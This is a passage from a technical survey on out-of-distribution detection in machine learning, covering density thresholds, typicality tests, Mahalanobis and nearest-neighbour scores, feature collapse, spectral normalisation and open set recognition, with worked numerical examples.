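Smyth then ran the system on a 34-metre antenna at Goldstone in California, where the experimenters introduced known hardware faults after 15 and 45 minutes. Between the eighth and tenth minutes, before any deliberate fault, the system reported an unknown state. A later inspection of the sensor data found large transients of unknown origin, although the report had at first looked like a false alarm. The classifier without a density model also detected a problem, but reported it as one of the known faults.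 In other tests Smyth left known faults out of the training data, and the combined system classified every one as unknown. A density model alone detected unknown states about as well, but was much worse at telling the known ones apart.

*Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis* (Smyth and Mellstrom, 1992) used kernel density estimation and mixture models to reject classes absent from training in a NASA fault-diagnosis task. *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* (Roberts and Tarassenko, 1994) fitted a mixture of normal distributions to recordings of ordinary states and used it to detect epileptic seizures. Both problems involved few measurements, a simple density model could fit the data well, and the faults or seizures tended to produce extreme values.

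### The assumption that novelties are evenly spread

A density threshold has a hidden assumption about what foreign inputs look like. Suppose a fraction π of new inputs are novelties, spread evenly over a region of volume V, so that their density is 1/V everywhere in it. An input is more likely to be a novelty than an ordinary input when

π/V > (1 − π) p(x), or equivalently p(x) < π / [(1 − π)V]

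The right-hand side doesn't depend on x, so the rule is a threshold on density. If novelties make up 1% of the inputs and are spread evenly from −20 to 20, the threshold in the numerical example is 0.00025. The rule then rejects inputs below −5.65 or above 5.65, including about one in 7,700 ordinary inputs.

Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, prove that for any false-alarm rate, the best test for novelties compares their density with p(x), the density of ordinary inputs. If novelties have constant density, this test reduces to a threshold on p(x). Otherwise, a threshold on p(x) can perform arbitrarily badly, even with a perfect estimate of p(x).

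Suppose all the novelties in the example fall near the midpoint, between −0.4 and 0.4. The density rule with α = 5% rejects only inputs beyond ±3.64, so it misses every novelty. A rule that rejected inputs between −0.42 and 0.42 would catch them all, also with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

Ruff and colleagues describe the even spread as a default for someone who knows nothing about the anomalies, and observe that methods such as kernel density estimation and the one-class support vector machine implicitly assume it. The default is reasonable for a sensor that can fail in many ways, but much less so for a dog breed classifier whose anomalies will mostly be other animals.

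Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999), in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, used engineering knowledge to model unknown converters. They had training data from only two converters, one fresh and one aged to the legal limit for emissions, because ageing a converter on a test bench was expensive. An ordinary density threshold would reject both a half-worn converter, which is still legal, and one worn beyond the limit. They therefore drew two regions by hand, one before the "bad" class and one behind it, and assumed that unknown converters were spread evenly within each. They conceded that this assumption was wrong and that such regions become hard to draw when there are many features. Smyth, who also used a flat density for the unknown state, called choosing a density for data of unknown origin "basically ill-posed". But he thought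 choosing a density threshold directly was difficult for the same reason, and regarded the flat density as a way of setting the threshold automatically.

Scott and Blanchard's remedy is to collect unlabelled inputs from the place where the system will operate. A single novelty in a high-density region looks ordinary, but many of them make the region more crowded than the training data would predict. If class C is added to the ordinary inputs and makes up a fifth of the total, the share of inputs around x = 2 rises from 50% to 60%. A large enough batch reveals this change, although the members of C still can't be identified from x. In the version of the example where C replaces half of B's share, p(x) stays the same, so the batch doesn't reveal the change either.

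### High likelihood for foreign images

Simple density models work poorly on images because images consist of thousands of pixel values. Deep generative models seemed to solve this problem. A normalising flow, for example, maps images to a simple distribution, usually a standard normal, through a series of invertible steps. Because every step is invertible, the network can calculate any image's density, which researchers call its likelihood.

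Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reported in *Do deep generative models know what they don't know?* that deep generative models can give images from a different dataset a higher likelihood than images from their own training source. In the best-known case, a flow trained on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images. A detector that flags low likelihood therefore does worse than chance on this pair. This failure is more serious than missing class C, because a person can tell a house number from a horse at a glance.

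The same thing can happen with an exact density model. Take inputs of 3,072 independent standard normal values, as many values as there are in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. If r is the distance of an input from the origin, its log density is

log p(x) = −2,823 − r²/2

For ordinary inputs, r² averages 3,072 and the log density averages −4,359. If a foreign source produces values with half the standard deviation, its r² averages only 768 and its log density averages −3,207. This gap of 1,152 is far larger than the typical variation in ordinary log densities, about 39, so practically every foreign input has a higher density than every ordinary one. A likelihood detector could therefore miss unusually bland images from a foreign source.

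With photographs, errors in the model may matter more. *Understanding failures in out-of-distribution detection with deep generative models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes the failures to misestimated densities. Close-ups of house numbers are very rare in the distribution CIFAR-10 was drawn from, so their true density should be low, and a model that assigns them a high density is wrong. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that the design of normalising flows biases them towards learning correlations between neighbouring pixels more than the content of the picture, which can produce this error. Smooth surfaces and sharp edges occur in both image collections, so a model of local patterns can predict the pixels of a house number well.

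A better model should help if the current one is wrong, but the rule itself needs to change if the true density of foreign inputs is high, as in the example with 3,072 values.

### Typicality

In the same example, the density is highest at the origin, where all 3,072 values are zero. The density there is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times that of an average sample, yet more than 99.9% of samples lie between 53 and 58 units away, around the square root of 3,072, which is 55.4.

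This happens because the density falls with distance as exp(−r²/2), while the volume of a thin shell at distance r grows as r³⁰⁷¹. The number of samples at each distance depends on their product, which peaks at about r = 55.4. If each value were the brightness of a pixel relative to mid-grey, the most probable picture would be a plain grey square, but actual samples would look like static.

A typicality test checks whether an input's density is normal for the source, so it flags densities that are too high as well as those that are too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues proposed such a test in 2019. It averages −log p(x) over a batch of N inputs and compares the result with the entropy, which is the expected value of −log p(x) under the training distribution. The batch is atypical if the two differ by more than a tolerance ε. With N = 1 the test applies to individual inputs. In the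 example, the entropy is 4,359 and −log p(x) at the origin is 2,823, which is 39 standard deviations too low. The test rejects both the origin and the foreign source with half the spread.

Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on an arbitrary choice of what to measure. One could measure the distance from the origin or the average of all the values. For ordinary samples the average is close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.018, so the origin, whose average is exactly 0, is typical by that measure. The following table compares the measures on four inputs, including one in which every value is exactly 1.

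| Input | −log p(x) | Distance from origin | Average value | Rejected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sample | About 4,359 | About 55.4 | About 0 | None |
| Origin | 2,823 | 0 | 0 | Typicality of density |
| Sample with half the spread | About 3,207 | About 27.7 | About 0 | Typicality of density |
| Every value equal to 1 | 4,359 | 55.4 | 1 | Typicality of average |

The last input is a plain, bright square. No sample of static would ever look like it, and its average is 55 standard deviations from 0, yet the typicality test on density accepts it. A low-density test also accepts it, along with the other three inputs. Li and colleagues overgeneralize when they state that a point at this distance from the origin has an atypical average, since most such points have an average near 0, as ordinary samples do. The objection they raise still holds, because each measure misses inputs that another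 would reject.

No finite combination of measures covers every foreign source. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that no method can guarantee better performance than chance without an assumption about which foreign sources are relevant. Class C illustrates this because, whatever a detector computes from x, some foreign source can produce the same values as the training data. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also question whether relevant foreign images lie where the training distribution has high density, as typicality tests assume. If the problem is an inaccurate model, a typicality test may catch some of the affected images, but it doesn't correct the model.

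### Dependence on coordinates

A density is a probability per unit of x, so it depends on the scale used to measure x. If waiting times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute, the density at t minutes is exp(−t). This is 0.99 for a wait of 0.01 minutes and 0.0067 for a wait of 5 minutes, so the five-minute wait is more suspicious. If we record the natural logarithm of the waiting time instead, the waits and their probabilities stay the same, but the density becomes t·exp(−t). This is 0.0099 for the short wait and 0.034 for the long one, so the short wait is now more suspicious.

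A transformation can change which inputs look strange only if it stretches some parts of the scale more than others. Changing from minutes to seconds divides every density by 60, so the order of the densities stays the same.

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) develop the objection in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*. In its most extreme form it makes every training density equal. Let F(x) be the cumulative distribution function, the probability that a training input is at most x, and replace x by u = F(x). By the rule for changing variables, the density of u is the density of x divided by the slope of F. That slope is p(x), so

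density of u = p(x) / p(x) = 1

In the numerical example, x = 0 becomes u = 0.5, x = 2 becomes u = 0.75, and x = 10 becomes a number about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ below 1. All three now have a density of exactly 1, so a density threshold must accept them all or reject them all. The transformation loses no information, because F is strictly increasing and x can be recovered from u, but even a perfect density model in u could not detect x = 10.

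A defender of the density view can reply that nobody would choose such contrived coordinates, and that a density is meaningful when measured in natural quantities such as pixel brightness or engine temperature. But there are often several natural choices. Loudness can be measured as air pressure or in decibels, and image files store brightness on a scale that isn't proportional to the physical amount of light.

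Someone who thresholds the density in a particular set of coordinates assumes that foreign inputs are evenly spread in those coordinates. An even spread over x is not an even spread over log x or F(x), so choosing the coordinates also means choosing an assumption about novelties. Li and colleagues point out that dividing the density of a stated foreign source by p(x) removes the dependence on coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. Typicality tests based on p(x) still depend on the coordinates. In the coordinate u, every input has a log density of 0 and so counts as perfectly typical.

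### Comparison with a background model

Another reply keeps the generative model but corrects for the parts of an image unrelated to its subject. *Likelihood ratios for out-of-distribution detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) divides the image's likelihood by its likelihood under a second model trained on randomly altered copies of the training data. The alterations are meant to destroy the content and leave general background statistics intact.

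A hypothetical example illustrates how the division can help. Suppose an input has 3,072 values, of which 3,000 describe the background and 72 the object, and all are standard normal in the training data. A foreign image has a plain background, with half the usual standard deviation, and a strange object, with twice the usual standard deviation. On average, the background raises the log density by 1,125 and the object lowers it by 108. The net rise of 1,017 makes the image look far more ordinary than the training images. Dividing by the density from a background model that has learned the first 3,000 values and assigns constant density to the other 72 cancels the gain of 1,125. The remaining drop of 108 is 18 times the standard deviation of the object's contribution among ordinary inputs, so the detector finds the image easily.

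The correction depends on the second model learning the background but not the objects. If it also learns about objects, dividing by its probability removes some of the evidence that the detector needs. If it learns too little about the background, part of the original problem remains. The ratio is also designed to ignore differences in background, so it will miss data from a new source that differs only in that way, such as scans from a different hospital's machine. That may be what the user wants, but it means that the person who chose the alterations has already decided which differences count.

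### Better density models and worse detection

If inaccurate models were the only problem, detection should improve as models improve. Li and colleagues tested this prediction with a one-dimensional example and three experiments.

In the example, ID inputs come from N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs come from N(2, 1). The density model is N(μ, 1), where the designer chooses μ. The exact model, with μ = 0, ranks inputs by their distance from 0 and has an AUROC of 0.855. Moving μ to the left improves detection even though the model fits the ID distribution less well. The AUROC is 0.919 at μ = −1 and approaches its maximum of 0.921 as μ goes to minus infinity, while the model's divergence from the true distribution, μ²/2, grows without limit. A model centred far to the left gives lower density to larger inputs throughout the relevant range, which is the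 best ranking here because the OOD distribution is the ID distribution shifted to the right.

The example proves that fitting p(x) and detecting a particular foreign source are different goals. It is a weaker objection to density thresholds when the source of the foreign inputs is unknown. If they came from N(−2, 1) instead, the exact model would still have an AUROC of 0.855, whereas the model with μ near minus infinity would drop to 0.079. The "optimal" detector has an advantage because it uses knowledge of the foreign source, which a density threshold doesn't require.

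This defence is harder to make for the experiments, because nobody tuned the models to the OOD data. Li and colleagues trained RealNVP flows of several sizes on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD source. The flows with the lowest likelihoods on new faces were poor detectors. As likelihood increased across the flows, AUROC rose at first and then fell. With a mixture of normal distributions fitted to a network's features, they found that every step that worsened the fit to ImageNet-1K improved the detection of ImageNet-OOD.

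The third experiment used a diffusion model, the kind behind many current image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and its loss on an image measures how badly it does so. The loss approximates a bound on the likelihood, so a high loss should indicate an improbable image. Li and colleagues took a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet-1K and used its loss as the score. It did reasonably well on iNaturalist's photographs of living things but very poorly on close-ups of textures. When they added noise to the texture images, the model often restored them accurately, although it had never trained on them. The ability to remove noise evidently carries over to unfamiliar images, so a detector that relies on high loss can miss them.

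This result shows that a more modern generative model can fail much as the flows did. It leaves open how an exact density p(x) over pixels would behave, because the Diffusion Transformer works on a compressed version of each image and its loss only approximates a bound on the likelihood.

Li and colleagues also describe a case in which even an exact density would be unhelpful. Suppose half the pictures in a training set show dogs, split evenly among a thousand breeds, and half show cats, split evenly among ten. Each dog breed then makes up one picture in 2,000 and each cat breed one in 20. A model that captures these frequencies gives any dog a hundredth of the probability of any cat, which makes dogs look more suspicious. For a user who wants to detect other animals, a better model would record only "dog" or "cat". Li and colleagues conclude that density should apply to a coarser description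 of the input that retains the differences that matter to the user. They add that the right description may be hard to specify even when the user can say exactly what counts as OOD.

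## Distance from the training examples in learned features

Pixels are a poor basis for judging how unusual a picture is. If a photograph shows black and white vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel flips the color of every pixel but leaves the content the same. A good classifier gives both versions similar features because they have the same label, so its features might supply the coarser description of the input that Li and colleagues recommend. On this third account, an input is OOD if its features are far from those of the training examples.

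### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a score that works with an existing classifier:

1. Pass every training example through the network and record its features f(x).
2. Average the features within each class c to get the class mean μ_c.
3. Compute one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, from the differences between each example's features and its class mean.
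4. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and take the smallest.

s_Maha(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ compares each deviation with the usual variation in its direction. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 10 adds 100 to the score in the first feature but only 1 in the second.

The score assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. Under these assumptions, it equals −2 times the log density of the nearest class, plus a constant, so thresholding the score is close to thresholding density in feature space.

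Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by its connection with softmax. If the classes are normal with a shared covariance, Bayes' rule gives exactly the class probabilities of a softmax layer. In the numerical example, with x itself as the only feature, the log-odds for B are

−½(x − 2)² + ½(x + 2)² = 4x

The x² terms cancel, so the class probabilities don't measure how far x is from both means. The Mahalanobis score keeps the x² term, so it grows with distance.

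A successful softmax layer, however, is not evidence that the features are normal. Suppose the density of class c is proportional to h(f)·exp(w_cᵀf), where h is any positive function that gives a proper density. Then h cancels in Bayes' rule, and the result is still a softmax layer. Lee and colleagues say only that the features "might" be normal. They also found that assigning each input to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as softmax. This supports the position of the boundaries between classes, but OOD detection depends more on the outer edges of each class.

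Their results for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as the OOD source, show where the improvement came from.

| Score | FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| MSP | 67.5% |
| Mahalanobis, final features | 45.5% |
| Mahalanobis with altered input | 7.7% |
| Mahalanobis over several layers | 8.6% |
| Mahalanobis with both additions | 3.6% |

The first addition changes every pixel slightly to bring the input closer to its nearest class, then recomputes the score. The second computes a score at each layer and takes a weighted sum. The plain Mahalanobis score, which uses only the final features, did better than MSP, but most of the improvement came from the additions. ODIN, an earlier method that alters the input to raise its softmax score, achieved 13.5%, far better than the plain Mahalanobis score.

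### The nearest-neighbour score

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the assumption of normal classes. They ran a standard test of normality on the features of each class, and every class failed at the 5% level. Their score requires only the stored features of the training examples:

1. Divide each training example's feature vector by its length, so that only its direction remains.
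2. Do the same for the new input, which gives a vector z.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance from z to every stored vector and sort the distances.
4. Use the distance to the k-th nearest vector, r_k(z), as the score.

Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet-1K.

The distance also gives an estimate of density. If the k-th nearest of n training examples lies at distance r_k from z, the density near z is roughly k/n divided by the volume of the ball of radius r_k around z, so a large r_k means a low density.

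The following table shows both scores for the numerical example, with x as the only feature and no division by length. The nearest-neighbour distances are approximate values for 10,000 training inputs.

| Input | Mahalanobis score | Distance to 50th neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 4 | 0.046 |
| x = 2 | 0 | 0.013 |
| x = 10 | 64 | 5.7 |
| Threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs | 3.4 | 0.048 |

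Both scores flag x = 10 and accept x = 2, where the Mahalanobis score has its lowest possible value. They differ narrowly at x = 0. The nearest-neighbour score accepts it because training examples from both classes count as neighbours, while the Mahalanobis score flags it because it measures distance to only one class at a time.

Dividing by length would remove the difference in this example, since 2 and 10 would both become 1. More generally, it makes the detector miss OOD inputs whose features have a familiar direction but an unusual length. In real networks, however, the division helps a great deal. ID inputs tend to have longer feature vectors than OOD inputs, so without the division two ID inputs can be far apart just because their vectors are long. In the ImageNet tests, Sun and colleagues report that the division reduced FPR@95 by 61.05%, which implies that the detector accepted nearly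 all OOD images without it.

Sun and colleagues describe their method as free of distributional assumptions, which is true for the training classes but not for OOD inputs. Their theorem shows that the score makes the same decisions as an estimated Bayes classifier, but it assumes that OOD features are evenly spread wherever the ID density is low. Density thresholds rely on the same assumption, applied to pixels instead of features.

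On CIFAR-10, with ordinary cross-entropy training, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR@95 of 29.2% over five OOD datasets, against 37.9% for the Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis score did much better on SVHN (9.2% against 28.0%) but much worse on scenes from Places365 (83.5% against 47.8%). With ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution dataset, the averages were 54.7% for nearest neighbours and 87.4% for Mahalanobis. Sun and colleagues suggest that the assumption of normally distributed features becomes less plausible with many classes and more complex data.

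Supervised contrastive learning, which trains a network to give members of the same class similar features, reduced the nearest-neighbour average on ImageNet to 38.5%.

### Feature collapse

Both scores depend on the network keeping the information that makes an input strange. A two-dimensional version of the numerical example shows what happens if that information is lost. The first coordinate is distributed as before, with means of −2 for A and 2 for B. The second is an independent standard normal variable for both classes.

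The second coordinate contains no information about the class, so the log-odds for B are still 4x₁. A network that keeps only the first coordinate, h(x₁, x₂) = x₁, can therefore classify as accurately as one that keeps both. The input (2, 50) has a second coordinate 50 standard deviations from the mean, and its Mahalanobis score on the raw input would be 2,500. But the network's feature is 2, the mean of B, so the Mahalanobis score on the features is 0. The nearest-neighbour score also accepts the input, and more training data would not change either result.

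The input here contains an obvious sign of a difference that the network discards, whereas class C at x = 2 was undetectable because the measurement itself contained no such sign.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes feature collapse as a feature extractor mapping out-of-distribution inputs to regions that in-distribution inputs occupy. Ordinary test results don't reveal the collapse, because the information the extractor discards is irrelevant to the known classes. In *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022), two networks had the same accuracy on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, although the features of one had collapsed much more.

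Partial collapse affects the Euclidean nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores differently. Suppose the network keeps the second coordinate but multiplies it by 0.01. The value 50 becomes 0.5, which may be too small to raise the nearest-neighbour score noticeably. The Mahalanobis score is still 2,500, because Σ⁻¹ undoes the shrinkage. If the network multiplies the coordinate by zero, no score computed from the features can recover it.

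### Networks that preserve distance

One remedy is to constrain the network so that inputs far apart have features far apart. The usual condition, called bi-Lipschitz, is that every pair of inputs satisfies

L₁·‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂·‖x − x′‖

with L₁ greater than 0. As *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) explains, the lower bound prevents collapse and the upper bound keeps small input changes from causing large feature changes. The network h(x₁, x₂) = x₁ violates the lower bound, because (2, 0) and (2, 50) are 50 apart but have identical features. With L₁ = 0.1, their features would have to be at least 5 apart.

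Residual networks offer a way to meet the condition. A residual layer adds a correction to its input, f(x) = x + g(x). Suppose the difference between two corrections is at most c times the distance between the inputs, with c below 1. The corrections can then cancel only part of that distance:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − c)·‖x − x′‖

Designers limit c with spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector (*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025)).

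In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) combined spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process, which replaces the usual final layer and becomes less certain as features move away from the training examples. Their method, SNGP, needed both changes on the two crescents, because the old output layer remained confident far from the data even with spectral normalisation, and the features still collapsed when only the Gaussian process was used. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* also constrains the features, but then estimates their density.

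Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for wanting distance awareness. They ask which predictions minimise the worst possible expected loss when the labels outside the training domain could be anything. If q(x) is the probability that x belongs to the training domain and there are K classes, the answer is

p(y|x) = q(x)·p(y|x, ID) + [1 − q(x)]/K

At x = 10, a q close to 0 would give A and B about 50% each instead of near certainty for B. The argument assumes that the training domain and the OOD domain don't overlap, which excludes cases such as class C at x = 2. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that equal probabilities can be too cautious. For example, a classifier trained to recognise trucks could sensibly favour "truck" for a pickup truck.

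SNGP requires a modest amount of extra computation. According to the original SNGP paper, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), each training step includes an extra normalisation and an update of a matrix whose size is the square of the number of final features. The overhead during prediction is small, whereas an ensemble must run several networks.

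The guarantee weakens with depth because the layers' bounds multiply. With c = 0.5 and ten layers, L₁ is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so the features of (2, 0) and (2, 50) are only guaranteed to be at least about 0.05 apart. Some implementations lack even this guarantee. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) points out that researchers often use constants above 1, for which the derivation fails. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) notes that batch normalisation, a common component that SNGP leaves unconstrained, can also stretch distances, and extends the constraint to cover it.

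*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) makes the stronger objection that small Lipschitz constants themselves increase collapse. For normally distributed inputs, a function with a small constant gives outputs concentrated around their mean. But this argument concerns only the upper bound on distances between features. Multiplying every feature by 0.1 makes the constant ten times smaller and brings all the features closer together, but leaves every Mahalanobis score unchanged.

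A more basic difficulty is choosing the input distance, which *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* describes as hard for high-dimensional data. The constraint on an image network usually preserves pixel-by-pixel distances between images. By this measure, the photograph of stripes and its shifted copy are very far apart, so a strict lower bound would force the network to keep a difference that the features were supposed to remove.

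### How much information the features contain

Li and colleagues tried to separate two causes of failure. The features may not contain the difference between ID and OOD inputs, or they may contain it but the distance score doesn't use it. To estimate the first, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to distinguish ID from OOD images by their features, using OOD examples that an ordinary detector doesn't have. They treat one minus the oracle's AUROC on new images as an error that no feature-based method can avoid.

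The oracle was applied to four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, with ImageNet-OOD, textures and iNaturalist as OOD sources. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the images in the harder collections.

The oracle can only draw a flat boundary, so "irreducible" is too strong for its remaining error. If ID features cluster around 0 and OOD features lie equally often around −5 and 5, a linear classifier does no better than chance, while distance from 0 separates the groups almost perfectly. Li and colleagues themselves call the oracle a proxy for the best possible performance. It is still a demanding comparison, because it consistently outperformed the best of six standard detectors in their tests on ImageNet-OOD.

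The second cause is irrelevant features. Suppose one known class has 501 independent standard normal features, and a foreign source shifts one of them by four standard deviations. Distance in that feature alone has an AUROC of 0.995. With all 501 features, the squared distance averages 501 for ID inputs and 517 for OOD inputs, with a standard deviation of about 32 in both groups. The AUROC falls to about 0.64 because chance variation in the other 500 features largely hides the shift.

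Li and colleagues measured this loss by applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to the ID and OOD features together. They kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever worked best. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers among the four networks, it closed nearly all the gap to the oracle.

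A real detector can't make this selection, because it requires OOD examples, and the best directions for one source may not suit another. On one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist. Two methods, Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, are designed to identify unhelpful directions from ID data alone. On the transformers, they gave little or no improvement over the ordinary Mahalanobis score.

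A small experiment by Li and colleagues shows collapse on real images. They trained a network to classify the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then tested it on images of dogs. Classifying the three training classes doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

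A network trained on more varied images should learn more distinctions. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks and found that the missing information decreased with scale, but very slowly. For the largest, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5%. The content of the training data can matter as much as its quantity. In a separate comparison of 54 networks using MSP, those first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come, were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. They had probably already learned to distinguish the supposedly new classes.

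### Earlier layers and other networks

Information missing from the final features may still be present in earlier layers, which is one reason Lee and colleagues combined several layers. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, tested this idea on recent networks, using confidence scores instead of distances. The final layer was usually the best single layer, but averaging the scores of three to six well-chosen layers often helped. With one version of CLIP, their method reduced the average FPR@95 from 45.6% to 29.0%. Transformers trained on labelled classes hardly benefited, and the best layers varied with the ID dataset.

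Yang, Kar and colleagues argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) that collapse is especially severe when all the training images come from one domain, such as satellite pictures or tissue slides. A classifier can learn to identify diseased tissue without recording that its input is a tissue slide, because every training image is one.

Their theorem divides the input into class features and domain features that are independent of each other, with the domain label constant throughout training. Training aims for a representation that keeps all the information about the class and as little else as possible. According to the theorem, the best such representation has zero mutual information with the domain features, meaning it contains no information about them. The second coordinate in the two-dimensional example behaves this way.

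The theorem applies to ideal compression, but ordinary cross-entropy has no term that penalises a network for keeping extra information. Yang, Kar and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice. They also state that their experiments don't measure the mutual information directly, so poor detection could mean that the detector uses the information inefficiently.

They tested eleven single-domain datasets, leaving out a third of the classes each time to serve as new classes from the same domain. The other OOD inputs came from eight collections, including handwritten digits and chest X-rays. The table gives the average FPR@95 for a ResNet-50 that they fine-tuned on each dataset. The average excludes a collection of rocks, which they treat as an outlier.

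| Detector | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Nearest neighbours in DINOv2, not fine-tuned | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 filter, then nearest neighbours | 64.3% | 2.5% |

The Mahalanobis score detects about 84% of images from other domains, so these networks must retain some domain information and have not collapsed completely. The results also vary greatly between foreign sources. For a classifier of colon tissue, MSP accepted 3.3% of chest X-rays but 96.1% of texture images. The detailed results give 38.2% for handwritten digits and an average of 53% over all eight collections, but the abstract reports 53% as the figure for digits.

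The strongest evidence that training on a single domain discards information comes from comparing DINOv2 before and after fine-tuning. The nearest-neighbour score in its features accepted 0.9% of images from other domains before fine-tuning and 25.4% after fine-tuning on the single-domain datasets. But fine-tuning improved detection of new classes in the same domain, reducing the share accepted from 79.7% to 61.9%.

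Yang, Kar and colleagues use two networks. A frozen DINOv2 first rejects inputs whose features are too far from those of the training images, with the threshold set to accept 99% of the training images. A detector based on the fine-tuned classifier then examines the rest. By design, the first filter wrongly rejects about 1% of in-distribution inputs, and unusual training images can weaken it. On the rock dataset, which included a marble countertop, the two-stage detector accepted 52.5% of images from other domains. Lowering the filter's acceptance rate for training images from 99% to 98% reduced this to 27.9%.

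## The possibility of an unknown class

The fourth account treats the list of known classes as incomplete. On this view, an input is OOD if it belongs to a class absent from training, and a classifier should be able to output "unknown". A large distance from the training examples marks an input as unusual but doesn't provide a label outside the known classes.

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) gave the first formal definition of open set recognition in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. In many of the applications they consider, nobody could list every possible class. For example, a biologist may want a program to find one species of fish among everything else in the water. A security system that checks a face against one claimed identity has to treat every other person as a possible impostor.

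*Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) sorts unfamiliar classes by what the designer knows about them. A "known unknown" has training examples but is of no interest, such as background scenery. An "unknown known" has no examples, only a description, such as "a horse with stripes" for a zebra. Open set recognition deals with "unknown unknowns", for which the designer has neither examples nor a description.

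An unknown class changes the denominator of Bayes' rule. If U stands for all the unknown classes together, then

p(B|x) = p(x|B)p(B) / [p(x|A)p(A) + p(x|B)p(B) + p(x|U)p(U)]

An ordinary classifier omits the last term. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021) point out in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* that calculating this term requires assuming a probability for the unknown classes. Scheirer and colleagues therefore used volume instead of probability, penalizing their classifier for assigning known classes to regions where it has no examples.

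### Open space risk

Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier recognises a given class and 0 elsewhere. Open space, O, is the region far from the known data. Let S_o be a large ball that contains both the training examples of the class and the part of open space that the classifier assigns to it. The open space risk is

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_{S_o} f(x) dx

This is the share of the region assigned to the class that lies in open space. Scheirer and colleagues justify it by the principle of indifference. Far from the data, there is no reason to prefer one label to another, so they treat all labels as equally likely. A constant probability over an infinite space can't sum to 1, so they use relative volume inside a ball. They describe the formula as "only one theoretical possibility".

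A classifier could avoid this risk by claiming almost nothing, so the full objective also counts errors on the training data. Open set recognition means finding the function f, within an allowed family, that minimises

R_O(f) + λ_r · R_ε(f(V ∪ K))

Here V contains the training examples of the class, K contains examples of other known classes, R_ε is the empirical risk (the error on those examples) and λ_r sets its weight.

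In the numerical example, suppose the training data lie within [−5, 5], where the source produces 99.9% of its inputs, and the whole space is [−L, L]. A linear rule labels (0, L] as B. The open part of that region runs from 5 to L, so the risk is (L − 5)/L. With the same classifier and data, the risk is 0.75 for L = 20 and 0.95 for L = 100, because it depends on a boundary that the designer chose arbitrarily.

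The effect grows with the number of dimensions. If the training data fill a ball of radius r_y and the whole space is a ball of radius r_o, Scheirer and colleagues obtain a risk of about 1 − (r_y/r_o)^d for a linear rule in d dimensions. In 100 dimensions, the risk is above 0.9999 even when the outer ball is only 10% wider than the inner one.

The outer boundary matters less when the classifier labels only a limited region. A rule that labels (0, 8] as B has a risk of 3/8 for every L above 8, and one that stops at 5 has a risk of zero. The second rule also makes no more training errors than the linear rule, so it scores better on the combined objective for any L. The inner boundary has a much larger effect on the classifier's decisions. If open space begins at 5, the classifier rejects about one B in 740, but if it begins at 4, the classifier rejects one in 44. The definition does not specify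 where open space begins, so the designer must choose.

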